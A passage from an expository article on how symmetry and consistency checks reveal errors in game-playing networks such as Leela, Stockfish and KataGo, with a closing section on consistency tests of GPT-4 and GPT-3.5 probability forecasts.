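| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

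Over all six endgames, the network alone made a mistake in 0.23% of positions. With 400 simulations, the rate fell to about one in 29,000, and with 1,600 to about one in 230,000. In the three-piece endgames, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play.

These figures don't show whether Leela's mistakes varied between equivalent positions, because Haque and colleagues kept only one version of each. They left the comparison of symmetric positions for future work. The total number of mistakes doesn't show this either. A test that kept one version of each position at random would find about 100 mistakes whether Leela misplayed 800 positions in just one of their eight orientations or 100 positions in all eight.

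Leela's network can be very wrong about individual positions. In one position with a white pawn against a black rook, moving White's king to d3 wins and moving it to c3 only draws. The network valued the position at 0.85 after the move to d3 and 0.91 after the move to c3, although the true values are 1 and 0. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. Unlike KataGo, Leela doesn't turn the board at random during a search, so even a failure this long doesn't show that the search would also fail on the mirror image.

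Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to samples of five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. They too removed symmetric duplicates.

Stockfish's results are still relevant to errors shared by equivalent positions, because its network has the only two symmetries of an endgame with pawns built in, the colour swap and the left-right reflection. In the endgame of bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in 4.3% of won positions and 7.5% of drawn ones. If it chose those moves from the network's values alone and no moves tied for first place, it would make the same mistakes in every equivalent position. A symmetry test of the network would find no disagreement between those positions.

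Leela, which has to learn the reflection, made fewer mistakes in this endgame, 3.4% and 3.6%. The two networks differ greatly in size and training, so this doesn't show that building in a symmetry does harm.

### Go puzzles with known results

Go has no tablebases for the full board, but some endgame puzzles split into small, separate areas that a program can solve exactly. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. In the starting puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a small mistake can lose the game. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network found a move that kept the best result, averaged over five runs.

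| Test set | Positions | Network alone | 100 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions adapted for the solver | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one large puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles have one or two. KataGo also played complete games against the solver from winning positions. It won 90.8% of the games that started from the third set and all of those from the fourth.

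Husna and Müller averaged five runs because KataGo's answers changed from one run to the next. On the published puzzles, the network without search averaged 12.8 correct answers, or 64 over five runs. Since 64 isn't a multiple of five, KataGo must have solved at least one puzzle in some runs and missed it in others. With no search involved, its random choice of orientation is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one. Some of the mistakes therefore probably occurred only in certain orientations. The study doesn't report results for each orientation, which would show whether they did.

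Other mistakes are almost certainly shared across orientations. In one published puzzle, K1 is the only winning move, but KataGo switched between three losing moves as the search grew. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that its estimated win rate stayed around 30% to 34% even after 200,000 visits, instead of the correct 100%. With KataGo's default settings, that search would have run the network about 25,000 times in each orientation. Deviations that depend on orientation should mostly have cancelled, but the estimate was still wrong by about 68 percentage points. Even if single outputs varied as much as in xela's position, their variance of 36 would be less than 1% of the squared error.

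More search didn't reliably help with the puzzles. The stronger network's success rate on the harder sets rose at first and then fell as the search limit grew from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one adapted puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later replaced it with a losing one. Husna and Müller found that KataGo hadn't learned the relative values of moves in long corridors (narrow open strips between the two players' territories) and often chose captures worth slightly less. Turning the board doesn't change how much a corridor is worth compared with a capture, so forced agreement would not correct that error.

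### Disagreement as a warning

When a network's outputs differ between equivalent positions, the difference can warn users that the network is unreliable there. The mean squared error across the equivalent positions is at least the variance of the outputs, so if the network outputs 0.6 for one position and 0.0 for the other, the error is at least 0.09. If it outputs 0.6 for both, this lower bound drops to zero, whatever the real error is. Wu's rule of thumb is that a Go network's outputs for equivalent positions differ less when it handles the position well, which gives users a practical reason to check the spread.

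The method determines how much of this warning remains. A program that averages has all eight outputs, so it could display their spread next to their mean. If the program instead turns each board to a canonical orientation, developers can skip that step and run the network on all eight boards. This works well for a network that trained on every orientation. A network that trained only on canonical boards may give strange values for the other seven because it has never received such inputs, so a large spread wouldn't mean that the position is difficult.

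A network with tied weights gives no such warning at any stage, and it has no untied version to test. Training a separate untied network would show where that network's evaluations of equivalent positions differ, but the tied network may be unreliable on other positions.

Losing the warning would also make errors harder to find. The genetic algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used on Leela measured success only by comparing the evaluations of a position and its rotated version. If the evaluation were exactly invariant, the difference would always be zero, and the algorithm would have nothing to improve. Wang and colleagues' method would still work, because it looks for ways to win games, but it requires training an opponent.

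Other consistency checks, such as the one for forced moves, would also still work. Suppose an invariant network outputs 0.6 in all eight orientations before a forced move and 0.1 in all eight afterwards, with the sign adjusted for the change of player. The network passes the symmetry test, but the two values should be equal, so at least one of them is wrong by at least 0.25. Leela failed the forced-move check more often than the colour-swap check, so checking forced moves would still reveal many errors.

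The identity explains why several checks are better than one. It holds for any group of positions with the same true value, including those before and after a forced move. A larger group can reveal some of the shared error as variance. But if the network outputs 0.6 both before and after the forced move, this check misses the error too. Fluri and colleagues also mention finding failures in Go programs by using boards that look equivalent to a human or a stronger program. This can find failures that exact symmetry misses, though the human or program may be wrong about which boards are equivalent.

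A long search can also give signs that its result is unreliable. In the puzzle where K1 was the only winning move, KataGo kept switching among three other moves. Forcing the network to agree across orientations wouldn't necessarily stop that, and a user who saw the switching would have good reason to distrust the result.

### Does fixing one inconsistency fix others?

If forced agreement made a model more accurate in general, other kinds of inconsistency should become rarer too. Fluri and colleagues tested this outside games, on two OpenAI language models that estimated the probabilities of future events. They wanted to know whether improving a model's results on one consistency check also improves its results on others, since developers can train against only a limited number of checks.

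They used three:

- Negation: the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. The test used 175 pairs of questions.
- Paraphrase: rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. The test used 104 questions, each with three paraphrases.
- Bayes' rule: for two events A and B, the probability of A given B times that of B should equal the probability of B given A times that of A. The test used 51 sets of four questions.

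To improve results on the negation check, the researchers told the models to write the opposite question first and then answer both together. A question and its negation should then lead to the same pair of questions, and so to consistent answers. The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
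| GPT-4 | Original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 | Negation | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Negation | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

GPT-4's answers passed the negation check much more often, but its paraphrase violations rose from 13 questions to 18 and its Bayes' rule violations from 30 sets to 35. The paraphrase increase is small enough that it could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's paraphrase violations also increased, while its Bayes' rule violations became rarer. Fluri and colleagues call this a small bit of evidence that improving consistency on one check doesn't necessarily improve it in general.

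They also tried the language equivalent of a canonical orientation, in which the model rewrites each question in a standard form before answering it. This didn't clearly improve results on the paraphrase check, where GPT-4's rate was 14.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 37.5%. Part of the problem was that the models didn't always turn different wordings into the same standard question, a difficulty that a Go program using a canonical orientation doesn't have.

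The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about games. It changed the instructions to a language model, whereas averaging and weight tying change a network's outputs by exact rules. It also couldn't measure accuracy, because the events in the questions hadn't happened yet. The forecasts may have been as inaccurate as before, despite the large improvement on the negation check. A direct test in chess would enforce a symmetry on one network and count the forced-move violations before and after. Comparing the network's values with tablebase results could then show whether they had become more accurate.
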